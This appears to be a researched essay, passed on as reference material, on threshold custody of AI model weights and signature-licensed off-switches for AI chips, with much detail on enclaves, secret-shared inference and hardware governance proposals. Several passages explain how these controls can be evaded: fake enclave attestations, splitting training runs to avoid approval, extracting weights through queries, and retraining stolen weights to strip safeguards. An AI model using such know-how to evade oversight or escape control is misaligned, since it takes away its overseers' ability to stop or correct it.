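Like a private key, the weights of an AI model are a secret file that gives power to anyone who has a copy. A company that wants no single employee, office or government to control its model can protect the weights well in storage by using the methods IANA uses for the root key. Those methods are much harder to apply while the model is answering questions, which a commercial model does all day.

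### How weights differ from a signing key

| | Root signing key | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A few hundred bytes | Up to a terabyte or more |
| Use | Minutes per quarter, in one device | Continuous, across many processors |
| Output | A short signature that anyone can verify | Text, code or images that no formula can verify |
| After a theft | Relying parties can stop trusting the key | The copy keeps working |
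| Substitutes | None | A similar model may do almost as well |

A thief could copy a 32-byte key onto a slip of paper. A terabyte of model weights takes about 22 hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, so the company has a chance to notice. But the thief doesn't need an exact copy of the weights, whereas a signing key with one wrong digit is worthless. Engineers often round weights to save memory, as *EnclaveX* (2026) did in tests that stored a Llama model's weights in eight bits each. Rounding from 16 bits to eight halves the file, and the model still works.

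A hardware security module (HSM) can keep a signing key inside the device because signing takes little computation. People at a root ceremony can also read the list of keys before the HSM signs it. A large model needs many processors working together to produce each answer, and people could not read every request before the model processes it.

Replacing the encryption key after model weights are stolen doesn't protect the stolen copy, just as it doesn't protect files already copied from an encrypted archive. A thief with suitable computers can run the weights indefinitely and retrain them to remove the model's safeguards, whereas a stolen signing key is dangerous only while relying parties trust it.

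People can also get much of a model's ability without taking the file, by training another model to imitate its answers, which is called distillation. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026), a review of 120 security studies of AI services, notes that attackers can steal weights through the interface customers use. In 2024, for example, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of a commercial model with a limited number of queries. A rival with enough data and computing power can also train a comparable model from scratch. A developer that guards its weights may therefore still see its lead shrink, whereas a well-made signing key stays exclusive until someone steals it or breaks the mathematics behind it.

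### Storing the weights

Suppose a model has a trillion one-byte weights, or one terabyte in total. The company encrypts the file with a random 32-byte key and uses Shamir's method to split the key into seven shares, any three of which can rebuild it. Each share is about 32 bytes long and fits on a smartcard, whereas splitting the weights directly would give each of the seven holders a terabyte to store. The company can then keep the encrypted file in several data centres, and someone who steals it learns nothing useful without three shares.

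If the encrypted file is the only copy, losing five shares means losing a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A fairly low threshold therefore makes sense, as it does for other archives.

Encryption protects only the copies the company has encrypted. Training leaves earlier versions of the weights on many machines, and, as with a signing key, nobody can prove that no other copy exists.

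Once three holders release the key, the company has to decrypt the terabyte of weights and load them onto its processors, where they stay in usable form for as long as the model is in service. This is the same problem secret sharing has when a key is reconstructed, except that the exposure lasts for months instead of minutes.

### Copying, running and modifying

Custody of weights combines the powers to copy, run and modify them, and an institution may want to divide each power differently. Copying is the most serious because nobody can undo it, and a person with a copy can run or modify it. Running the weights means getting answers from the model. Modifying them means replacing or retraining them, for example to add a hidden behaviour. A company might allow nobody to copy the weights, let millions of customers run them through its service, and require five of seven people to approve a modification.

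A company can protect model weights in use in four main ways. It can release the storage key only to protected hardware, compute on shares of the weights, split the model among participants so that none of them ever holds all of it, or require two employees to approve access.

| Approach | Copying | Running | Modifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold release to an enclave | Blocked unless the hardware or the approved program fails | Divided when a machine starts, but not for each answer | Divided if the program accepts only approved weights |
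| Secret-shared weights | Takes enough servers acting together | Divided for every answer | Often, one server can corrupt the weights |
| Unextractable Protocol Models | Takes a machine at every stage at about the same time | Takes a machine at every stage | A participant can alter its own stage |
| Two-person rule in a company | Takes two employees, or one who gets around the rule | Usually not divided | Divided if the rule covers changes |

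### Releasing the key to an enclave

A secure enclave is an isolated area of a processor that protects running code and data, even from the machine operator's own software. It protects a whole program roughly as an HSM protects a key. Before sending their shares to an enclave, the holders need to know what program it is running, which they learn through remote attestation. *Attestable Audits* (2025) explains that the chip measures its firmware and the program loaded into it, then signs the measurements with a key that nobody can extract.

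A 3-of-7 release could work like this:

1. The company starts the approved program in an enclave, and the program creates a fresh key pair.
2. The chip signs a statement containing the new public key and fingerprints of the firmware and program.
3. Each holder's machine checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the approved ones.
4. Three holders encrypt their shares with the enclave's public key and send them.
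5. The program rebuilds the storage key, decrypts the weights and starts answering questions.

No person has the storage key. If the program has no command for exporting weights, the operator can't copy them by ordinary means. This protection depends on how well the holders review the program. If they approve a fingerprint without examining the code behind it, they are only trusting whoever wrote the code.

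Running a model in an enclave slows it modestly. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, report a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found a 4–8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100 processor. *EnclaveX* measured a larger overhead of 11.2% to 38.3% on the newer H200, though the overhead fell as the inputs got longer. Several cloud companies already sell AI services that run in enclaves.

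The threshold must be met each time a machine starts, but not each time it answers a query. If a service has 1,000 machines and each restarts once a month, the holders would have to release their shares about 33 times a day. They would soon let their computers release shares automatically to any enclave with an approved fingerprint. The holders would then mainly decide which versions of the program to approve, and they could do this carefully because it comes up less often.

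A holder who changes her mind can refuse to serve new enclaves, but those already running have the key. The program could require fresh approval from three holders every day and erase the weights without it. Any five holders could then shut the model down by withholding approval, whether deliberately or through carelessness, provided the operator couldn't tamper with the program's clock.

The holders also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Allen and colleagues warn that a manufacturer working with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake enclave, though they add that this wouldn't necessarily expose enclaves already in use. A fake enclave would still be enough to defeat threshold release, because all seven holders could follow the rules, send it their shares and so give the agency the weights.

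Physical attacks have defeated some enclaves, so the holders must also trust whoever guards the building. Some newer designs tie the attestation to a particular registered machine in a secured data centre, so the holders at least know whose guards they are trusting. When researchers find a flaw in a version of the firmware, the holders can stop accepting that version's fingerprint. This protects later releases but can't recover weights that someone has already extracted.

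### The OpenMined trial

In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined tested joint control of an enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The test addressed cases where an outside evaluator has secret test questions, the company has secret weights, and neither wants to hand its secret to the other. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the trial, which used an H100 enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

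GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the Institute's questions, so neither side risked anything confidential. Each organisation put its asset on its own server, along with a made-up version in the same format. A researcher used the made-up versions to write the test, then submitted the code with rules for its inputs, outputs and running conditions.

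Both organisations reviewed, approved and signed all the code. The enclave then received the model and the questions over an encrypted channel, ran the code, sent the results to the researcher and shut down. Beers and Toner (2025) stress in their account of the trial, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, that either party could refuse any computation. The arrangement was therefore a 2-of-2 scheme for this one use of the model.

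The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so human steps took up nearly all the time. Trask and colleagues want to shorten the approval, and participants suggested something simpler to check, like the lock icon in a web browser. But half an hour seems acceptable for an occasional evaluation, and reviewers who see only an icon are no longer checking much themselves.

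The trial divided permission to run one test but did not divide custody of the model. With a real model, Anthropic would have kept its own copy and could have run or changed it without asking the Institute. Secrecy was also incomplete, because Anthropic could read the evaluation code and the researcher could see the model's architecture.

A later pilot used real secrets. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluation organisation AVERI and then Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses. But the enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators' prompts would have been more exposed than Google's weights if Google had been willing to attack its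 own hardware.

### Computing on secret-shared weights

Servers can also run a model without rebuilding its weights anywhere, much as key holders in threshold signing can sign without rebuilding the key. Each server has a share of every weight and of the user's question, and together they compute shares of the answer. Each server can add secret numbers using only its own shares, but the servers have to exchange messages to multiply two secret numbers.

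*SecureRouter* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) describes a standard method for two servers. Suppose the weight is 5 and the input is 9, again modulo 97. Each number is the sum of two random-looking shares. A dealer has already given the servers shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Sum, modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 60 | 42 | 5 |
| Input | 30 | 76 | 9 |
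| a | 50 | 67 | 20 |
| b | 90 | 18 | 11 |
| c = a × b | 40 | 83 | 26 |
| Result | 75 | 67 | 45 |

The servers subtract a from the weight and b from the input, then reveal the two differences to each other. These are 82 and 95. They tell neither server anything about the weight or the input, because neither knows a or b. The product they want is

c + 82b + 95a + 82 × 95.

Each server computes its part from its own shares, and one of them adds the last term. The results, 75 and 67, add up to 142, or 45 modulo 97, which is 5 × 9. The servers have to use new random numbers for every multiplication, because reusing them would reveal the difference between two secret numbers.

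A language model needs billions of multiplications to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. Servers can batch these multiplications, but the functions between them are harder. One such function, softmax, turns a list of scores into proportions and takes many rounds of messages between the servers. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that BERT-base, a small language model that normally runs in under a second, can take more than 60 seconds this way.

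Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems for running models under cryptographic protection. The largest conventional model with full protection has had 13 billion weights since 2024, while the largest public models have passed a trillion. They also used published measurements to estimate the time per token for larger models:

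| System | Parties | 7–13 billion weights, measured | 70 billion, projected | 405 billion, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two servers and a dealer | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds | 6.4 minutes |
| PUMA | Three servers | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee | Two parties | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |

An ordinary 70-billion-weight model takes tens of milliseconds per token. At SIGMA's projected speed, a 500-token answer would take about 16 hours. That excludes the time to send the dealer's single-use material, about 1.4 terabytes at this size, which would add another 20 minutes over a fast local network. PUMA's figure also excludes the time to read the prompt, which may explain why Allen and colleagues put PUMA at roughly five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

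Recent improvements are small next to this gap. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on two servers with one graphics processor each. A pass over 64 tokens took 10.6 seconds and used 160 gigabytes of single-use material. SIGMA took 12.5 seconds on the same machines.

Many of these systems were also built to hide the user's question rather than the model. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public by default, though their method also works with secret-shared weights. Das and colleagues note that multiplying by weights takes more work when the weights are shared. A company that wants shared custody should therefore check whether a system's published speed was measured with secret-shared weights.

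If different organisations run the servers, this approach gives each of them some control over every answer. In a two-server system, either can stop the model at once, but the two can also combine their shares and keep a complete copy forever. The dealer is also a risk. It knows that a is 20, so if either server sends it the published value, 82, it can add the two to get 102, which is 5 modulo 97, the secret weight.

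Most of these systems assume that the servers follow the rules, even if they try to learn secrets. A server that breaks the rules can add 1 to its share of a weight and so raise the weight by 1 without knowing its value. Designers can guard against this, but doing so adds considerable overhead.

The server operators also can't read the requests, so they can refuse to run the model but can't pick out dangerous requests to refuse. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that private inference may make it harder to monitor abuse, and suggest access controls, limits on use and checks on any outputs the system reveals. Giving several parties a vote on requests they can't see is therefore of limited use to an institution that wants them to supervise a model.

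In *SLIP-SEC*, Jain, Lokam and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) propose splitting a model's computation unevenly between a trusted machine and an untrusted one, so that whoever runs the untrusted machine can't steal the model. This suits a company that runs its model on other people's hardware. It doesn't share custody, because whoever controls the trusted machine still controls the model alone.

### Models that no participant holds whole

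*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) starts from a model whose layers are divided among many participants, so that none of them needs the full set of weights. The first group of machines, called a stage, runs the first few layers and passes the intermediate results to the next stage, which runs the next few. Several machines run copies of each stage in case one drops out.

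Someone could still copy every stage of the model by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. Long and colleagues prevent this by changing the weights every few seconds or minutes without changing the model's output. Suppose a two-stage model multiplies its input by 6 and then by 4. The participants pick a random factor, multiply the 6 by it and divide the 4 by it, so the model still multiplies its input by 24.

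| Random factor | First stage | Second stage | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| 3 | 36 | 2/3 | 24 |
| 5 | 180 | 2/15 | 24 |

A thief who copies the first stage when it is 12 and the second when it is 2/15 gets a model that multiplies by 1.6. He may have learned the latest factor, 5, by taking part in the last change, but he doesn't know the factor before it, 3. The protocol makes newcomers wait so that they can't take part in two changes in a row.

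In a real model, the factor is a large random matrix, T. If V is the last weight matrix of one stage and U is the first of the next, the participants replace V with VT and U with T⁻¹U, so T and T⁻¹ cancel. For a Llama model with a billion weights, T has about 4.2 million entries. This resembles share refresh, since each participant's piece keeps changing while the whole stays the same.

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 changes to two small models, with half a billion and one billion weights, and found almost no effect on how well the models predicted text. Changing the weights every 30 seconds added about 3% to the response time and 10% to the memory needed. When they joined mismatched layers of the larger model and retrained the result, reaching a set level of accuracy took at least 60% of the computing power needed to train a model from scratch to that level. A thief with every stage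 would therefore save at most 40% of that computing power.

The overheads are tiny compared with those of secret-shared weights, but the evidence is very limited. Long and colleagues simulated everything on one machine, without real networks or attacks that exploit timing. The 60% figure comes from the attacks they tried, and a better attack may exist. Das and colleagues report that researchers have recovered weights from other systems that relied on shuffling instead of cryptography. Long and colleagues also describe a shortcut, which they consider hard to arrange and easy to block. If the same input passes through the model at two different times, a thief can compare the intermediate results and may be able to solve for the missing factor.

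The method also assumes that most participants are honest and that no attacker can hold a machine at every stage at once. If ten machines run each stage, an attacker with one machine at each stage, a tenth of the total, could hold the complete model. Random assignment makes this unlikely, but adding more copies of each stage for reliability makes it easier.

The method also doesn't help if someone already has the whole model. A company that trained its weights in its own data centre and then divided them could keep a full copy, like a dealer who kept the secret. The participants therefore have to train the model together from the start. In tests on versions of GPT-2, joint training worked as well as ordinary training and took 1.6% longer.

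Long and colleagues want to let strangers jointly fund a model's training and share the income it earns. They concede that their design also stops anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights, and could help people run harmful services beyond the reach of the authorities. To stop the model, a court would have to reach every machine running one of its stages, and the protocol hides which machines those are. The design also makes it hard for a safety institute with a good reason to examine the weights to copy them.

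### Two-person rules inside companies

AI companies can also keep the weights whole and control who can access them. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among more than 100 controls. OpenAI said in 2024 that employees needed approval from several people to access storage containing weights, and that these permissions expired after a set time.

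This is dual control enforced by software. It stops one dishonest or deceived employee from copying the weights through the normal route. It gives less protection if an administrator can change the access system alone, so the company also needs dual control over changes to that system.

Programs that use the weights are a bigger gap. The software that answers customers needs the weights at all hours, and no second person approves each use. An intruder who takes over such a program can bypass the approval process, much as the DigiNotar intruder used signing keys that staff had left active. Anthropic's 2025 controls therefore also limited outgoing traffic, which takes advantage of the weights' size. A terabyte is as much data as roughly 170 million 1,000-word answers, so copying it from a server that normally sends text should stand out. At one megabit per second, copying it would take 93 days.

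Both approvers under a two-person rule also work for the same company, so an executive could order them to cooperate, and so could a government with power over the company. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to reduce basic insider risk, but the ASL-3 standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. A two-person rule therefore should not reassure outsiders that no government could get the weights.

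A company could address part of this by giving outsiders some shares of the storage key. Under a 3-of-7 scheme, employees holding at most two shares could not decrypt the stored weights by themselves. The company would also need enclaves, because its engineers could otherwise copy the weights from the machines that run them.

### Approving changes to a model

The power to modify the weights is the easiest of the three to share, because it can use an ordinary signing key. Seven people, some from outside the company, could each hold a share of the key, and any five of them could approve a new version of the weights by signing its short hash. The enclaves would then load only weights with a valid signature.

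Here, the model's custodians are in nearly the same position as the root's. They sign a short message every few weeks, anyone can verify the signature, and the enclaves, as relying parties, can switch to a new key if someone steals the old one.

The signers still have to decide whether a new version is safe, which they cannot determine from its hash. They would need test results from people they trust, and a way to confirm that the tested weights have the same hash as the ones they are about to sign. An enclave evaluation like OpenMined's could provide this confirmation by including the hash in its signed report. None of these measures would stop a thief who has a copy of the weights from modifying them.

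## Shared control of AI computing power

A signature on a new version of a model controls only the enclaves that check for it. Designers could build a similar check into AI chips, so that a chip stops working unless it regularly receives a valid signature. Whoever holds the signing key then decides when the chip runs. Control of computing power is therefore easier to share than control of model weights, and more like control of the root key, because the keyholders can withdraw permission by not signing again.

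### From request to expiry

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a small circuit called a security block, which controls some essential part of the chip, such as a switch that sends data left or right. The block keeps a usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers up. With seven keyholders and a threshold of three, it could work like this:

1. The block generates a nonce, here a random 128-bit number that identifies one request, and the owner's computer sends it to the keyholders.
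2. Three keyholders approve the request, and their machines jointly sign the nonce. The signed nonce is a licence.
3. The owner's computer passes the licence to the block, which checks it against the nonce and a public key built into its wiring.
4. If the licence is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work until it gets another licence.

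The owner can't use a licence twice, because the next request has a different nonce. The block counts operations instead of hours, so it doesn't need a clock. But an owner could collect licences on idle chips and use them after the keyholders had stopped signing. The rules Petrie lists don't limit the size of the allowance, so a working design should add a limit.

An attacker might bypass one block, so Petrie would scatter thousands of them across each chip. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

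The number of signatures is a bigger problem. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. The keyholders' computers would have to sign these automatically. The keyholders could instead combine a day's nonces in a tree of hashes, like the one in Certificate Transparency, and sign only the top hash. Each block would then need a proof of 31 hashes along with the signature. Three people could sign the top hash once a day, but they would have to trust whoever built the tree.

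### Who would sign, and for what

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed a much simpler scheme in *d/acc* (2025). Industrial AI hardware would run only if it received weekly signatures from all three of a group of major international bodies, at least one of them not linked to any military. The aim was to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Buterin said he would support this if he became convinced that legal liability was not enough.

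The signatures in Buterin's proposal would be the same for every chip, so the three bodies could not shut down only one country or company. He sees this as protection against exemptions, especially for militaries, but it also means the bodies could not stop one dangerous project without stopping everyone else.

Using the same signature for every chip creates a problem that nonces avoid, because a chip without a trustworthy clock can't determine whether a signature is from this week or last year. The chip could record which signatures it had used, but one that had been switched off for a year would have 52 unused weekly signatures, enough to keep running for a year after a pause began.

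*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A FlexHEG puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which handles everything that goes in or out. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its secrets and can destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

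The guarantee processor can apply rules to the chip's work. To limit the size of a training run, for example, each processor attaches a signed receipt to its results that records how much computation went into them. The next processor adds its work to the total and stops if it would exceed the limit. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments could have the power to change the rules. The device might also require a firmware update every three months or so and stop working without it.

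Several researchers have proposed a narrower use of signatures, in which a large training run can't start until every required party has signed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares this to the two-person rule for nuclear weapons.

| Proposal | What the signatures permit | Who signs | Can the signers single out one user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's weekly signatures | A week's use of all covered chips | Three international bodies, all required | No |
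| Embedded off-switches | A fixed amount of work by one block | Left open; perhaps regulators or treaty members | Yes |
| FlexHEG licences | General use, or one kind of work | Left open; perhaps a majority of a group of governments | Yes |
| Training approval | One large training run | All the required parties | Yes |

None of these is close to deployment. Ansari's April 2026 survey rates 20 ways to govern AI hardware on a four-point scale: "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" and "speculative". It rates off-switches and FlexHEG as "requires R&D", and by then nobody had built either one or tested it against physical attacks. Multiparty control of training runs gets the lowest rating, "speculative". It has no prototype, and nobody has settled how to choose the signatories, manage their keys or proceed when one of them doesn't respond.

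Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, the mechanisms would be widespread between mid-2032 and January 2035. Governments can impose a design on the whole industry only while a few companies make all the advanced chips. Ansari expects that period to end around 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones, so even the fastest schedule might be too slow.

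### What happens when nobody signs

In all these proposals, chips or training runs need signatures to proceed. Designers could do the reverse and let chips run until they receive a signed order to stop. With a threshold of 3-of-7, the choice has these effects:

| | Signatures needed to continue | Signatures needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any three keyholders can | Keep the chips running | Halt the chips |
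| If five keyholders refuse or are missing | The chips halt | Nobody can halt the chips |
| A thief who has the signing key can | Run chips without permission | Halt other people's chips |
| An owner who blocks all messages | Soon loses the use of the chips | Keeps the chips running |

At the invented 10% rates used earlier, the chance that at least three keyholders are corrupt is 2.6%, and the chance that at least five have lost their shares is 0.018%. If chips need signatures to keep running, there is a 2.6% risk that corrupt keyholders can prolong something dangerous and a 0.018% risk of an accidental halt. If signatures are instead used to stop the chips, there is a 2.6% risk of a malicious halt and a 0.018% risk that nobody can stop them.

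Raising the threshold for stop orders doesn't make them equivalent to licences, because the two rules treat absent keyholders differently. Five keyholders have to withhold their signatures to end a 3-of-7 licence, and five have to sign a 5-of-7 stop order. Suppose four want a halt, two don't, and the seventh is unreachable. The chips stop under the licence rule because only two people will sign, but they keep running under the stop-order rule because only four will.

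Stop orders also fail against an uncooperative owner, who controls what reaches the chip and can disconnect it. Petrie and colleagues conclude that an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off-switch. The DNS root's signatures already expire in a similar way.

Expiring licences risk halting chips by mistake. Suppose each of Buterin's three bodies has an independent 1% chance of failing to sign in any given week, because of a strike, a cyberattack or a budget dispute. The chips would then halt by accident about 1.5 times a year. If a halt were needed once a century, there would be about 150 false halts for every necessary one. Any of the bodies could also threaten to withhold its signature to get something else it wanted. With a 3-of-7 threshold and the same 1% chance, an accidental halt would require five bodies to fail in the same week, which would happen about once in ten million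 years, although a war or a flaw in shared software could make it far more likely.

A wrongful halt would interrupt every service that depends on the chips, including any that hospitals relied on. The chips would run again once the signatures resumed, so most of the harm would be temporary, whereas a failure to stop a dangerous AI system might be permanent. That difference could justify some false alarms, but surely not one or two a year. If they were that frequent, people would stop taking the system seriously, and signers would be under pressure to sign months of approvals in advance, which would make a quick pause impossible.

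If the keyholders destroyed or lost too many shares, even an accidental halt would be permanent. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places. He also suggests licences that last for days, to leave time to restore a broken connection or even carry licences to a data centre on a storage device. With a longer licence, a data centre can keep running through longer interruptions, but a deliberate halt can be delayed by up to the licence's full length.

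It seems better to set different defaults for different uses. Petrie and colleagues describe a baseline ruleset, which they liken to a bill of rights, that a FlexHEG device falls back on when its licence expires. The device could still work in small clusters or run approved programs, such as a particular model with particular safeguards. If too few keyholders were available to renew a licence, new large training runs would stop, which can usually wait, but a hospital's software would keep running. A 5-of-7 threshold might suit training approvals, where a delay does relatively little harm, while 3-of-7 would suit general operating licences.

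Owners can't be forced to update a baseline, so if an approved model later turns out to be dangerous, or the rule about small clusters has a loophole, the keyholders can't reliably correct the mistake on devices already in use.

### A key that nobody can change

Petrie wants the public key fixed in the chip's read-only memory as part of its wiring, so that nobody can substitute another key by accident or on purpose. The keyholders can't replace it either. If factories make a 2028 design for three years and owners run the chips for five, the key has to stay secure until 2036.

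The institution can still replace keyholders by resharing, but it can't retire a stolen key, because the owner of smuggled chips would welcome a forged licence and would never install an update that blocked it. By contrast, a DNS resolver can accept a new root key through RFC 5011 because its owner wants to reject forgeries.

Attackers could also break the cryptography itself. Petrie's main design uses ECDSA. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, using one in that design would be a poor choice now. Petrie suggests giving each chip several kinds of block, some with quantum-resistant signatures and some with secrets agreed in advance instead of public-key cryptography. An attacker who broke one method would still have to break the others. Petrie would also use different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not unlock them all.

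These precautions limit the damage but provide no way to change the key. A succession rule could allow changes by separating the power to issue licences from the power to appoint the people who issue them, much as the root separates its two keys. The chip's wiring would contain the public keys of three independent institutions, each for a signature scheme based on a different kind of mathematics. Any two institutions could sign a certificate naming the current licensing key. The certificate would include a fresh nonce from the chip and cover at most a year's work, after which the chip would need a new certificate.

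A stolen licensing key would work only until the chips' certificates expired. If the licensing group lost its key or broke up, two of the three institutions could appoint a new group. The chips would keep working and stay under control even if one institution lost its key or a cryptographer broke one of the three methods.

The blocks would need more circuitry to check and store certificates, and any two of the institutions could seize control together. The designers would also have to decide what the chips should do if two of the institutions ceased to exist. Falling back permanently on a baseline ruleset seems safer than a total shutdown or unlimited use.

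### Chips already sold and chips in hostile hands

None of this affects chips already in use. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, if every new chip had an off-switch, older chips would provide 10% of the total computing power after 33 months and about 4% after four years. A halt could then meet Buterin's target of cutting computing power by 90–99%.

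But the older chips, apart from those that wear out, would still provide as much computing power as all of Nvidia's chips do on the day the rule takes effect. They could train any model that could be trained then, and better algorithms would let them do more each year. Their owners might not need to put them in one place. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections.

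Firmware updates might add a weaker licence check to some existing chips. Petrie earlier proposed a check that uses the security features already in those chips, but he warns that a skilled physical attack on a single point could defeat it.

A government that has the chips on its territory can take them apart. Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret project with about a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. The attackers would have to alter thousands of tiny circuits on each chip without damaging neighboring ones. Ansari agrees that even a state could not do this economically at scale, but thinks 40,000 transistors per block leaves little room once designers add protection against electrical glitches and similar attacks.

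A state would do better to corrupt the design or the factory, because one hidden flaw could unlock every chip in a production run. Petrie proposes auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips. Ansari argues that hardware need not withstand every attack by a state if tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, which is also how nuclear inspections work. The evidence helps only if other countries are willing to act on it. Petrie and colleagues admit that a country able to make its own chips could leave an agreement by making them without the mechanism.

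### What the approvers can see

The keyholders cannot tell from a nonce what the chip will do. They might know the owner's name and the chip's registered location, but a licence for a weather simulation looks the same as one for training a dangerous model. Without more information, they can base their decision only on whether they trust the owner.

People who approve training runs individually have a description to judge, but the developer writes it. The developer could also split one large run into several too small to need approval. Ansari cites an analysis by the research organisation RAND showing that the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could be disguised as 58 runs of 10^22 each. FlexHEG receipts should expose such splitting, because the totals carry over with the results from one run to the next, but they would not expose work done on chips without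 guarantee processors.

Guarantee processors could also report which data a developer used or how a model scored on a safety test, but they can't report what a user intends. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching for flaws in a computer system, which involves the same computation whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. The approvers can therefore confirm facts about a run, but they need evaluators, inspectors or intelligence agencies to tell them whether it is dangerous.

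### Objections from chipmakers and governments

Nvidia's public position, quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Customers may avoid chips that someone else can turn off, and a flaw in the shutoff mechanism could affect all the chips at once. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law points to the Clipper chip, a US government design from the 1990s that gave the authorities a way into encrypted phone calls. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T revealed a major flaw in it, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

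The comparison is only partly fair, because the Clipper chip gave access to private conversations, whereas a security block only checks a signature and, in Petrie's main design, contains no secret to steal. Someone who stole the licensing key could allow chips to run but could not shut them down. The objection is much stronger against signed stop orders, because a thief could use the key that signs them to attack every customer. Even with licences, faulty blocks could stop legitimate work. Petrie also acknowledges that secure data centres may worry about the roughly 10 kilobytes of nonces that leave each chip, since a dishonest manufacturer could hide stolen data in them.

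Governments that import chips worry instead that a country controlling the licences could cut off their AI industries during a trade dispute. Petrie and colleagues would require several major states to approve the rules, so that none could easily use them for its own purposes. This helps only if the states are rivals. Under a 3-of-7 threshold, five allied governments could still cut off a country by refusing to sign for it. A country outside the group might prefer Buterin's scheme, in which the signers could not harm it without harming themselves.

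Petrie and colleagues concede that a worldwide system for controlling computing power would have "significant potential for abuse". They reply that governments will adopt such controls only if they come to see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that governments would then probably impose some form of oversight anyway. This is a reason to develop the technology, but it gives no assurance that whoever ends up with the keys can be trusted.

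### Laws and products in late 2026

The US Congress is considering a much weaker measure, the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the package.

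The Act would not create signature-licensed chips. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, the text says that nothing in it should be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside an approved area.

Even tracking has met resistance. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips. Foster's account is plausible, since Dorsey notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) that developers have demonstrated one method on H100s. It measures how long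 a chip takes to answer a message from a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby.

On 30 November, Nvidia began requiring companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where the chips are, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). This gives Nvidia and US auditors information, but it doesn't divide control over the chips among several parties.

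Research on limiting chip performance continues, for example in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026). The closest commercial precedent may be Intel On Demand, which unlocks extra features on a processor after the customer buys a licence. Only Intel has to give permission. Ansari notes that Intel On Demand resembles a RAND proposal under which an AI chip without a current licence would drop to 1% of its normal performance.
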